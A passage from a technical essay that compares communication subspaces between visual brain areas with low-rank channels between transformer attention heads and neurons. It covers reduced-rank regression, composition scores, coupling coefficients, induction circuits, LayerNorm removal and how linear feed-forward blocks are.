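$$y_1 = a - b = 2d, \qquad y_2 = 2b - 2a = -4d$$

The second target's weights are −2 times the first's, so B has rank 1. If a and b both rise by 5, neither target neuron changes. The source's largest fluctuation is private, and everything the targets receive comes from the remaining 10%. An analyst who first reduced the source to its largest principal component would keep c, discard d, and predict none of the targets' activity.

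Large weights are not a reliable guide either. Wu and Pillow give an example in which one source neuron has twice the weights of another but one-ninth the variance. Each neuron contributes its variance times its squared weight to the target's variance, so their contributions have a ratio of 4 to 9. Rank-1 regression keeps the second neuron and captures 69% of the target's variance. The best rank-1 approximation to the weight matrix, which ignores the neurons' variances, keeps the first and captures 31%.

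The V1 recordings also contained private activity, which predicted other V1 neurons but not V2. Semedo removed the source activity along the directions that predicted V2. As expected, the remaining activity could no longer predict V2, but it predicted the V1 target with 31% of the original performance. He also predicted both targets from V1's largest shared fluctuations. These predicted the V1 target nearly as well as the predictive directions did, but he needed more of them to match the predictive directions for V2.

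The subspace seems to depend more on the connection weights between V1 and V2 than on the fact that only some V1 neurons project to V2. Byron Yu, who co-led the 2019 study, makes this point in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019). Semedo tested it with a simulated source of 10,000 neurons. From 100 recorded source neurons, the regression found about 15 dimensions whether 5% or all of the source neurons projected to the target. The number fell, to 4.6, only when he built the connection weights from five shared patterns.

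Private directions could let an area send different information to different targets. For example, an area that represents an object's colour and movement could send colour to one area and movement to another, if those areas read different subspaces. Semedo showed in a small simulation that this works, but the V1–V2 recordings don't establish that the brain uses subspaces for this purpose.

### Does the subspace change with context?

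In *Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace*, Srinath, Ruff and Cohen (2021) recorded from visual area MT and the superior colliculus, which helps direct eye movements. Two monkeys watched a pair of moving patterns for a change in direction, and a cue indicated which pattern was more likely to change. The monkeys detected 76.5% of moderately difficult changes at the cued location and 51.8% at the other.

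When the monkeys attended to the location that the recorded neurons responded to, MT activity predicted activity in the superior colliculus better, but the number of MT dimensions needed for the prediction did not change. In an example session, two or three dimensions were enough in both conditions, and attention improved prediction however many dimensions were used. Attention seems to change how much activity is transmitted through a fixed subspace, without adding dimensions to it.

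There are other ways to read the result, though. The number of dimensions can stay the same even if the directions change. R² can also rise because the target becomes less noisy. In the two-neuron example, if each target neuron has noise with four times the variance of its signal, R² is 0.2. Halving the noise variance raises it to 0.33 without changing B. Srinath and colleagues did check whether changes in the correlations between pairs of neurons explained the improvement, and found that they did not.

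Other recordings suggest that the directions can change. In mice, *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* reports "rapidly shifting communication subspaces" between V1 and a higher visual area, which change depending on context. Semedo found that the V1 directions that predicted V2 activity while the animals viewed patterns differed from those that predicted it during spontaneous activity.

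The low-dimensional pattern seems fairly general. Semedo also found it between V1 and V4, another visual area, in awake monkeys performing a task. In simultaneous recordings from eight brain regions, linear models explained about 12% of the variance in held-out activity, and leaving out any region made more than 99% of the models worse.

### What a linear method can find in a nonlinear system

V2 probably performs nonlinear operations on its input from V1, which is a reason to doubt a linear regression between them. Semedo partly addresses this doubt by analysing small fluctuations around the response to one pattern at a time, where even a nonlinear mapping can look linear.

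In the thesis, Semedo also tested linearity directly by finding the subspace for one orientation and using it to predict responses to the others. Performance fell gradually as the orientations moved apart, reaching about 75% of the best achievable when they were perpendicular. It did not fall in data he simulated with a single linear map. The real mapping is therefore not strictly linear, although the useful directions overlap heavily across orientations.

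He then simulated targets that squared a weighted sum of the source activity before generating spikes. Reduced-rank regression still recovered roughly the right number of dimensions. A linear model makes inaccurate predictions in this case, but it can still find which source directions affect the target.

The most direct test used distance covariance analysis, which finds directions with any statistical dependence between source and target, linear or not. Semedo subtracted the linear predictions from the V2 activity and applied this method to the residuals. The analysis found a nonlinear dependence along directions inside the communication subspace that the regression had already found.

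A communication subspace is therefore evidence about which source directions matter to a target, but much weaker evidence that the target responds to them linearly. The regression would also entirely miss some nonlinear links, such as a target that squares a quantity centred on zero. Semedo acknowledges that his method needs the interaction to be at least partly linear.

More recently, *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* built one kind of nonlinearity into the model by adding a third variable, the modulator, which can change the relation between source and target. The modulator might be running speed, pupil size or the activity of another group of neurons. It acts as a gate, so the model is linear when the modulator's value is fixed.

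### Why most of the variance stays unexplained

The linear model left about 85% of the variance in V2 unexplained. That could be because V2 mostly computes something nonlinear, but noise and unrecorded neurons would have the same effect.

To measure the effect of noise, Semedo generated artificial targets by applying a linear map to the real V1 activity and then drawing their spike counts at random. Linear prediction performed 95% as well on the real data as on the simulated data for the V1 target, and 70% as well for the V2 target. A linear map with random spiking therefore accounts for almost all of the V1–V1 result. The remaining gap for V2 could come from nonlinearity or from unrecorded inputs.

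To measure the effect of missing neurons, he simulated targets that were an exact weighted sum of a large source population, with no added noise. Recording 100 of 500 source neurons gave an R² of 0.28, and recording 100 of 10,000 gave 0.10. A perfectly linear transfer could therefore produce an R² near 0.15, but the simulations don't rule out a substantial nonlinear part.

### Prediction without a connection

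Two areas can predict each other without any link between them if both receive input from a third. Suppose a signal z with variance 1 reaches both areas, and each adds independent noise with variance 1:

$$x = z + \text{noise}_1, \qquad y = z + \text{noise}_2$$

The covariance of x and y is 1 and each has variance 2, so R² is 1/4. That is higher than the average V1–V2 score, even though nothing passes from x to y. With several common inputs, the regression would find several dimensions that would look like a communication subspace.

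Subtracting the average response removes one common input, the picture, but not changes in arousal or signals from other areas. Semedo also tested V1 and V2 neurons that respond to different parts of the visual field, which are less likely to be directly connected. For these neurons, the predicted variance fell from 15% to 6%. A single dimension was enough for the prediction in 29 of 40 data sets, and the predictive dimensions were similar to V1's largest shared fluctuations. This suggests that a broad common signal explains some of the prediction between areas, and that the smaller, more selective dimensions depend on how closely the neurons match in the part of the visual field they respond to.

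Reduced-rank regression doesn't establish direction either. An analyst can swap X and Y and refit the model, and in the attention experiment prediction improved in both directions. Timing gives a little evidence about direction. Semedo found that V1 activity led V2 early in each viewing and V2 led V1 later. A neuroscience seminar abstract on the listings site World Wide describes Delayed Latents Across Groups, a method that aims to separate signals flowing in both directions at once.

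Wu and Pillow describe the method as fundamentally correlational, and Srinath and colleagues define the "communication" they measure as shared variability in responses to the same stimulus. Intervening on one area is a stronger reply to the objection that common input could explain the correlation. The mouse experiments in *Dynamic causal communication channels* briefly silenced one area while recording the other, and each area affected the other within a tenth of a second.

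Common input is a serious problem in transformers too. Two attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can send anything to the other within that layer. But both read the same residual stream, so a regression could predict one head's output from the other's very well.

### The same regression in artificial networks

Researchers have applied reduced-rank regression to artificial networks, mainly simulations of brain circuits. *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* applies it to 50 neurons from a simulated sender network and 50 from a simulated receiver network. *Distributed and dynamical communication* applies it to 80 neurons from each of two model areas. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* derives the subspace mathematically for a circuit model.

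*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* instead builds the subspace in by connecting two model networks, representing auditory and prefrontal cortex, with low-rank weights. With this design, researchers can study what such a subspace could do, but not whether training would produce one.

Semedo's simulations are more informative about the method because he knew the true connections. The regression recovered low-rank maps accurately, but not high-rank ones. In one simulation, a source population of 10,000 neurons was connected to 30 target neurons by a 30-dimensional map. The regression found only about half of those dimensions because it had only 100 of the source neurons and limited data.

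An analyst of a trained transformer can record every activation without noise, on as many inputs as they like, so any variance that a linear fit misses must come from nonlinearity or from other components. Common input would still be a problem, but the analyst can also inspect the weights and intervene on the activations.

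## Can the channels between transformer components be read from the weights?

Semedo had to estimate the subspace between V1 and V2 statistically because the connection weights in a monkey's brain are unknown. In a transformer, those weights are available as matrices. An analyst can multiply them to see how much a target reads from the directions that a source writes to, without running the model on any text.

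### Why a write followed by a read is one matrix

Suppose a source writes Wu to the residual stream, where W is its fixed output matrix and u is what it computed on this input. (Vectors are columns in this section, so matrices multiply them from the left.) If everything else in the stream adds up to r, a target with input matrix R receives

$$R(r + Wu) = Rr + RWu$$

The source's share is RWu for any r. Elhage and colleagues call the product RW "virtual weights" because it connects the two components as if they were adjacent, no matter how many layers are between them. For an attention head, W is the matrix $W_{OV}$ and u is the attention-weighted average of the stream vectors the head attends to. For a single neuron, W is one vector and u is one number.

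The product describes only the direct route. For heads 3.0 and 7.9, it leaves out anything that the four feed-forward blocks between them compute from head 3.0's output. It also leaves out the normalisation just before head 7.9 reads the stream.

A head computes its queries, keys and values from what it reads, so an earlier head can affect a later one through any of the three. Up to a constant, the later head's attention score from position i to position j is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK}$ combines its query and key matrices.

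- In query composition, the earlier head changes the later head's query. The product is $W_{QK}^\top W_{OV}$. The S-inhibition heads affect the name-movers this way.
- In key composition, it changes the keys, and the product is $W_{QK} W_{OV}$. A previous-token head affects an induction head this way.
- In value composition, it changes what the later head copies. The product is the later head's $W_{OV}$ times the earlier head's. Head 3.0 affects head 7.9 this way.

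Value composition is the simplest case. If one head copies information to a position and another head copies it onward, the two act as a single copying step whose matrix is the product of the two heads' matrices. Query and key composition change where the later head attends, so they don't reduce to copying.

In the two-layer model without feed-forward blocks that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, only key composition was significant. It came from a single first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token. (A software bug introduced an error into their original figure of these scores, and they later added a corrected one.)

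### The coupling coefficient

In GPT-2 small, the virtual weights between two heads form a 768 × 768 matrix, which is too large to inspect for thousands of pairs. Elhage and colleagues therefore reduced each product to a single composition score. Wang extends the score to any source and target, including neurons and the embedding matrices, and calls it the coupling coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

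The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Wang shows that the square of C is a weighted average:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

Here $q_l$ is the share of the source's squared gain that lies along its l-th output direction, $p_k$ is the same share for the target's k-th input direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between those two directions. Suppose a source writes along two perpendicular directions with gains of 3 and 1. Their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. A target that reads only the first direction has a C of 0.95, and a target that reads only the second has a C of 0.32. If the target reads neither, C is 0.

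This formula also gives the alignment expected by chance. The squared cosines between one direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each averages 1/d. C² is a weighted average of such terms, so its mean under random rotation is exactly 1/d for every kind of pair. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the chance level for C is about 0.036. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads, so a pair with a cosine of 0.5 is at about 14 times the chance level.

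Such pairs are far more common than chance would predict. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs in which one neuron could feed another in a later layer. If their directions were random, about 14 pairs would have a cosine above 0.2. Wang found 140,927, of which 2,066 were above 0.5. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation between the activations of the neurons in those 2,066 pairs is 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

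C measures how selectively two components are aligned, not how much information passes between them. If a source writes equally along all 768 directions and a target reads them all equally, all the information gets through, but C is exactly at chance. Two heads that use the same 64 directions with equal gains have a C of only 0.125. C also doesn't depend on sign, so it doesn't show whether the source raises or lowers what the target computes. The gains come from the weights, so C doesn't account for how much the source's activity varies along each direction. The regressions on brain recordings showed that this omission can reverse a ranking, because a large weight on a nearly constant signal contributes little.

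### Channels with one or two dimensions

Merullo and colleagues applied the composition score to whole heads in GPT-2 small and got mostly noise. Pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact in the Mary circuit didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

They got much clearer results by splitting each head into parts. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

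$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction $v_i$, multiplies the reading by a gain $s_i$, and writes the result along one direction $u_i$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pieces. One piece of the S-inhibition head 8.6 had a composition score with the name-mover head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for the pieces of 8.6. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant piece. Head 3.0 was aligned with the S-inhibition heads mainly through two pieces.

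The channels therefore had one dimension for query composition and two for value composition. But for key composition, no piece stood out between the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5. This may be because a previous-token head has to pass on the identity of the previous token, and distinguishing thousands of possible tokens takes more than one or two dimensions.

To test whether the channels mattered, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more attention head 9.9 gave to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the best-aligned piece from one S-inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7–14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. When they instead kept only the best-aligned piece in each S-inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3, compared with 0.04 when they kept only the highest-gain piece. The direction a head writes to most strongly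 is therefore not necessarily the one a later head uses.

In another experiment, they replaced an S-inhibition head's output with a vector along its channel and varied the vector's length and sign. At one end of the range, head 9.9 avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it avoided the second, regardless of which name was correct. The channel thus carries a position, which fits the earlier finding that these heads communicate by pointers.

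The same channels seem to be involved in a harder task, the laundry list task, in which a prompt lists several objects to buy and then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. With more than two objects, changing one channel was not enough to direct head 9.9 to each of them. Merullo and colleagues therefore varied the channels of three S-inhibition heads together, which gave a three-dimensional space. Different regions of this space directed head 9.9's attention to different positions in the list. The middle positions occupied wedge-shaped regions that narrowed as the list grew and began to break up at nine or ten objects.

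Crowding of this kind could explain why the model does worse on longer lists. When Merullo and colleagues moved the three channels to the region for the correct object, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. This shows that the space can direct the head's attention, but the experimenters had to supply the correct object's position. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also get worse as lists grow, though more slowly. Nobody has traced that decline to a crowded subspace.

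### Which signals make a head attend?

Alignment between two matrices shows that one head could influence another. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the signals that actually made a head attend to a particular token in a particular prompt. They start from the singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$, which splits the attention score into separate terms:

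$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i^\top u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k^\top x_j)$$

Each term multiplies a reading at the attending position by a reading at the attended position. The stream vector $x_i$ is a sum of component outputs, so each term splits further into one contribution per component. The method then looks for a small set of contributions whose removal would stop the head from attending to the attended token. Franco and Crovella trace whole circuits this way from a single run of the model, without a comparison prompt. They also report a surprising degree of coordination across heads.

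The softmax complicates the search because a component's effect on the attention weights depends on how much it raises one score relative to the others. If a head gives "Mary" a score of 3 and "John" a score of 1, the attention weights are 88% and 12%. A component that adds 5 to both scores would account for most of Mary's new total of 8 but leave the weights unchanged.

The 2025 method approximated the softmax with a linear function, but Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the actual attention weights. They rank contributions by their estimated effect on the weight on the chosen token, then remove them in that order, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. They also treat each pair of a component and a direction as a separate candidate, whereas the older method chose components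 and directions independently.

For the Mary task, the new circuits have far fewer links on average, down from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. Franco and colleagues attribute spurious components in the older circuits to the linear approximation, but this comparison changes both steps at once. Most of the remaining signals used only one direction of $W_{QK}$. This extends the evidence for low-rank channels to more models and tasks, at least for signals that control attention.

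The signals a head uses depend on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits changed with the order of the two names, and in Pythia-160M, a small open model, they changed with minor differences in wording. When Franco and colleagues gave a model the same task in several languages, it reused many of the same components but often with different signals. The weights determine a fixed list of directions through which a head can receive signals, but finding out which ones it used requires running the model.

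### Mapping every pair in a model

Wang computes the coupling coefficient for every possible source and target in seven models, the largest of which, Pythia-6.9B, has 130 billion pairs. This is feasible because the coefficient can be calculated exactly from small matrices as wide as one head, without building the full products. Computing the map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.

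In each model, 70–89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition. Wang calls pairs above that range "super-coupled" and pairs below it "avoidant". The results for GPT-2 small were:

| Kind of composition | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

Value composition was mostly avoidant in all seven models, and Wang leaves the reason open. A plausible guess is that heads in separate subspaces interfere less with one another's content. The models learn this avoidance, since only 2–3% of pairs were outside the range on either side before training. In Pythia-160m, many pairs were above chance by training step 1,000, but most of the avoidance appeared later.

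These percentages are weaker evidence of communication than they seem. Random rotations of 64-dimensional heads produce little variation in C, so a weak coupling can be many standard deviations from chance. Training also makes components use some directions of the stream more than others, and two heads that both use these directions will score above chance even if neither depends on the other. Because Wang accepts that trained weights should differ from random ones, he selects links by comparing each head pair with others of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart, which keeps 1,051 of 28,512 candidates in GPT-2 small.

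A clustering algorithm then divided the linked heads into five groups. One group, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's strongest induction heads and two of the three name-movers. The previous-token head 4.11 had the strongest key coupling to each of the five induction heads. Merullo and colleagues had found no dominant piece in head 4.11's link to head 5.5, so the whole-head score may work better when a signal is spread over many directions.

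### Does the map predict what a model does?

Wang tested the 30-head group on prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. A model can predict the second half only by copying from the first. He measured this with the induction gain, which is the average loss on the first half minus the average loss on the second. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, in units called nats.)

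Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of GPT-2 small's induction gain. Doing the same to random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer, removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so other heads in the group also mattered. Loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.51 nats. These results are good evidence that the weights contain information about function, although Wang tested only the group whose function he already knew.

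The evidence from other models is more mixed:

| Model | Heads in group | Gain removed | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads, matched in number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

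A value above 100% means the model predicted the copied half worse than the first half. The result is as clear in GPT-2 medium as in GPT-2 small. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads was almost as damaging as removing the group, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so half of the layer-matched control heads came from the group. Removing random heads from outside the group had an effect of only 2.9%, but we can learn little about which channels matter from a group that large.

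The couplings between neurons and heads also partly predicted which neurons support induction. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they were coupled to the five induction heads. Fixing the top 1,000 (2.7% of all neurons) removed 19.5% of the induction gain, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Fixing the top 100 removed less than 1%, so this support is spread thinly over many neurons.

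### A two-dimensional subspace for copying

Wang claims that two directions of the residual stream carry most of a model's ability to copy from context. To find them, he added up the couplings of all the attention heads and embedding matrices and took the ten directions with the highest totals. Of those, he chose the two whose coupling to position was strongest relative to their coupling to token identity, because induction depends on position. He then deleted both directions from the stream before every layer and before the final unembedding.

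For comparison, he deleted the two directions along which the stream's activity varies most on ordinary text (activation PCA). Each cell below shows the share of the induction gain removed, then the rise in loss on ordinary text.

| Model | Wang's two directions | Activation PCA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 nats | 87.4%, +7.0 nats |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 nats | 88.5%, +7.7 nats |
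| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 nats | 86.6%, +3.4 nats |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 nats | 42.0%, +3.8 nats |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 nats | 78.0%, +7.2 nats |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 nats | 84.5%, +8.2 nats |

The deletions removed 82–96% of the gain, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. But the deletions also badly damaged ordinary prediction. A rise in loss of 1.3 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by 3.7, and a rise of 9.7 nats divides it by about 16,000. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so after the deletion the Pythia models could predict hardly anything, and it is not surprising that they also stopped copying.

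The claim is better supported in the GPT-2 models, where Wang's directions are more selective, though they do not always remove more of the gain. In GPT-2 medium and large, activation PCA removed more of the gain but raised ordinary loss by more than twice as much as Wang's directions did. In Pythia-2.8B, using the two main directions of the model's positional signal removed more of the gain (87.9%) and raised ordinary loss less (6.5 nats).

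The method also needs more than the weights for the Pythia models. Pythia encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so it lacks the matrix of position embeddings that the method compares directions with in GPT-2. Wang estimated such a matrix from the stream's activity on random tokens. The result also depends on which positional directions are chosen. In Pythia-160m, the two directions with the highest total coupling removed only 46% of the gain.

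### What the weights leave out

Wang says that his map shows potential connections, not what actually passes through them. For example, Merullo and colleagues found that one piece of head 8.3 in GPT-2 small was more strongly aligned with the queries and keys of head 9.9 than any piece of any other head. But deleting that piece changed head 9.9's preference for "Mary" over "John" by less than 0.01. The channel may matter on other text, since head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next. When Merullo and colleagues added its signal to the stream, head 9.9's attention to those words rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent.

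A strong coupling can also be unnecessary for the task it serves. Head 4.11 has the strongest key coupling to all five induction heads, but holding its output fixed, alone, removed only 1.9% of the induction gain. Other heads may supply the same information, which we can't tell from the coupling between one pair of heads.

For query and key composition, the strength of a coupling also doesn't determine its effect by itself. An attention score multiplies a reading at one position by a reading at another. If a source contributes 2 to the key-side reading and the query-side reading is 3, the source adds 6 to the score (ignoring the gain). If the query-side reading is 0, the source adds nothing, however strong the coupling, and if it is −3, the source subtracts 6. The source's effect on the score is linear only while the other side stays fixed, and the same source can write to both sides. The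 softmax then makes the source's effect on the attention weights depend on the scores of all the other tokens.

Rotary position encoding, which Pythia and many newer models use, rotates queries and keys by amounts that depend on their positions, so the effective matrix between them changes with distance. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limit of their method. Wang's formula contains no rotation, so for Pythia's query and key couplings it describes the case where the distance is zero. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the stream vectors first, which leaves one fixed $W_{QK}$ per head but makes its inputs depend on position.

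### Removing normalisation

On the direct route from a write to a read, normalisation is the only nonlinear step. Wang handles most of it by folding the fixed parts into the weights. If $\tilde{R}$ is the target's input matrix after this folding, the target receives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\tilde{R}x + \text{constant}$$

where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the stream vector's entries. The remaining factor, 1/σ(x), is the same for every source at that position, so it doesn't change which source contributes most to a given target there. It does change the strength of the signal from one sentence to the next, and the uncertainty compounds along a path with several steps.

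In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) gradually removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 small while continuing to train it on 500 million tokens, a fraction of its original training data. He concludes that these layers don't play a crucial role once a model is trained, though they help keep training stable.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL. The normalisation layers must be removed one at a time, because removing them all at once destabilises the model. An extra training penalty helps keep the stream's standard deviation similar across positions, so that a constant can replace it. The resulting models had slightly higher loss than models that had the same extra training but kept their normalisation. Longer training didn't close the gap, so normalisation seems to provide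 a small benefit that the other weights can't replace.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a less drastic version that gradually removes the internal normalisation layers together and keeps only the final one, just before the unembedding. The resulting losses are in the same range as those of the models with no normalisation. This version is almost as useful for tracing links between components, because the only remaining normalisation comes after every head and feed-forward block.

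In these modified models, RW describes the direct transfer exactly, so the transfer is linear by construction. But the extra training also changes the other weights, so a channel found in a modified model still needs to be checked in the original.

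## How much of a layer's work can one linear map reproduce?

The virtual weights between two components leave out whatever the layers in between compute. If one fitted matrix could predict the outputs of those layers, an analyst could include that matrix in the product, and the whole path between the two components would be linear on average.

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) appears to show that one linear map can reproduce nearly all of a layer's work. It compares the residual stream before and after each layer in GPT, Llama, OPT, BLOOM and other models, and reports a near-perfect linear relationship, with a score of 0.99.

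### Why the 0.99 score is misleading

Let X hold the stream vectors before a layer, with one row per token, and let Y hold the vectors after it. Razzhigaev and colleagues centre both and scale each so that its squared entries sum to 1, which gives $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$. Their score is

$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y} \rVert_F^2$$

where A can be any matrix. This is the R² of the best linear map from X to Y.

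The trouble is that Y contains X. A layer adds an update U to the stream, so Y = X + U, and a map that just copies X already predicts most of Y. Suppose the update is one tenth the size of the stream, uncorrelated with it and wholly nonlinear, so that no linear map from X predicts any of it. If the stream has variance 1, the update has variance 0.01 and Y has variance 1.01. The best map copies X and misses all of U, so the score is

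$$1 - \frac{0.01}{1.01} = 0.99$$

In this example, the R² for the layer's own work is 0. No update of that size can bring the score below 0.99, whatever the layer computes, because adding an arrow one tenth as long as X turns X by an angle whose sine is at most 0.1. The score is always at least 1 minus the square of that sine.

Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed this. When they subtracted X and scored only the update, the score fell significantly, and they partly attribute the high scores to how little each block adds to the stream. Most of the 0.99 therefore comes from what the stream carries over, which was already known to be linear.

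They found that fine-tuning seven models on four tasks raised the update's score in all 28 cases, by between 0.004 and 0.38, so how linear a layer's work is depends on what the model has been learning. They also found that the full stream's score falls during pretraining, but this is less informative because the score could fall just because the layers learn to write larger updates.

### Measuring feed-forward blocks directly

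A feed-forward block's output, before the model adds it to the stream, does not contain a copy of the block's input, so a linear map from input to output cannot fit well just by copying. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, fitted such maps for BERT, an early Google model that reads text in both directions, using almost 900,000 tokens. The maps left 30–60% of the variance in the output unexplained, depending on the layer.

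The most detailed measurements are in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026), which introduced the term linear recoverability. Whipp ran three small models, each with 12 blocks and a 768-dimensional stream, on Wikipedia text. For every feed-forward block, he fitted the exact least-squares map from its recorded input to its output and tested the map on held-out tokens.

| Block | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
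|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Linearity does not vary with depth in the same way across models. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function, yet GPT-2 is least linear in its later middle blocks, where Pythia is fairly linear. Whipp concludes that linear recoverability is a learned property of each block. But the two models also differ in how they encode position and in whether attention and feed-forward blocks run in sequence or in parallel. The comparison therefore rules out the activation function as the explanation, but not the rest of the architecture.

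The profiles hardly changed when he switched from Wikipedia to *Moby-Dick* or to a book of mathematical puzzles (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99). Individual values are less certain. GPT-2's block 10 scored 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with about twice as many tokens, and 0.43 in a five-fold cross-validation. This variation is much smaller than the gap between 0.996 and 0.22, but small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

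Whipp also investigated what the linear map misses. The block may simply multiply a few pairs of features, as AND does with two bits. To test this, he kept the best linear map fixed and added 16 learned products, each of two linear readings. The median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gain did not correlate with how much the linear map left unexplained. This rules out a small number of products as the main explanation. But a block in these models has about 3,000 neurons, and if each detected a different conjunction, 16 products would also recover very little.

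How linear a block appears depends heavily on how the map is fitted. When Whipp trained a linear map for GPT-2's block 1 by gradient descent, it reached an R² of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution scores 0.95. The inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, and gradient descent learns the weights for directions with little variation very slowly, so a plain linear layer needed about 50,000 steps to converge. An undertrained fit can therefore make an almost linear block look strongly nonlinear. Any score that relies on a trained approximation carries this risk, including the cosine between a component's true and approximated outputs used in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021).

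### Replacing a block and measuring the loss

Another way to measure a block's nonlinearity is to replace the block with the linear map and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Rewiring the Transformer with Depth-Wise LSTMs* (2020) proposed this for whole layers. Results are usually given in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens.

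In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) fitted a linear map to each feed-forward block on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then replaced one block at a time with its map. The table shows the smallest and largest rise in perplexity among the blocks he tested in each model.

| Model | Parameters | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | +0.38% | +3.7% |
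| Pythia-160M | 162M | +8.6% | +118% |
| Pythia-410M | 405M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

The row for GPT-2 Medium leaves out its first block, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to linearise. The first block is also the critical one in Pythia-2.8B, where replacing it with a linear map raises perplexity from 17.7 to about 108. Replacing any one of the blocks in layers 7 to 15 of that model raises perplexity by less than 4%.

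The loss in performance is small when only one block is replaced. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any single block in layers 2 to 15 with a linear map raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. If these increases just compounded, replacing 12 of those blocks would raise it by at most 34%. When Balogh replaced 12 middle blocks at once, perplexity rose by 246%. Each map was fitted to the inputs its block receives in the intact model, and errors from earlier replacements change those inputs. So even if most blocks are nearly linear individually, it doesn't follow that a linear map can replace a long stretch of the model.

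Balogh also argues that some of the nonlinear blocks were harmful, because GPT-2 Medium's perplexity fell by 13.5% when he linearised four middle blocks and trained the rest of the model further. His control experiment is evidence against this, because perplexity fell by 14.8% with further training and no linearisation. It fell by 17.3%, more than in the control, only when the model could mix the linear maps with the original blocks. Whipp ran a similar check on GPT-2 small and found that a block improved far more with extra training on Wikipedia than its linear replacement did with the same training.

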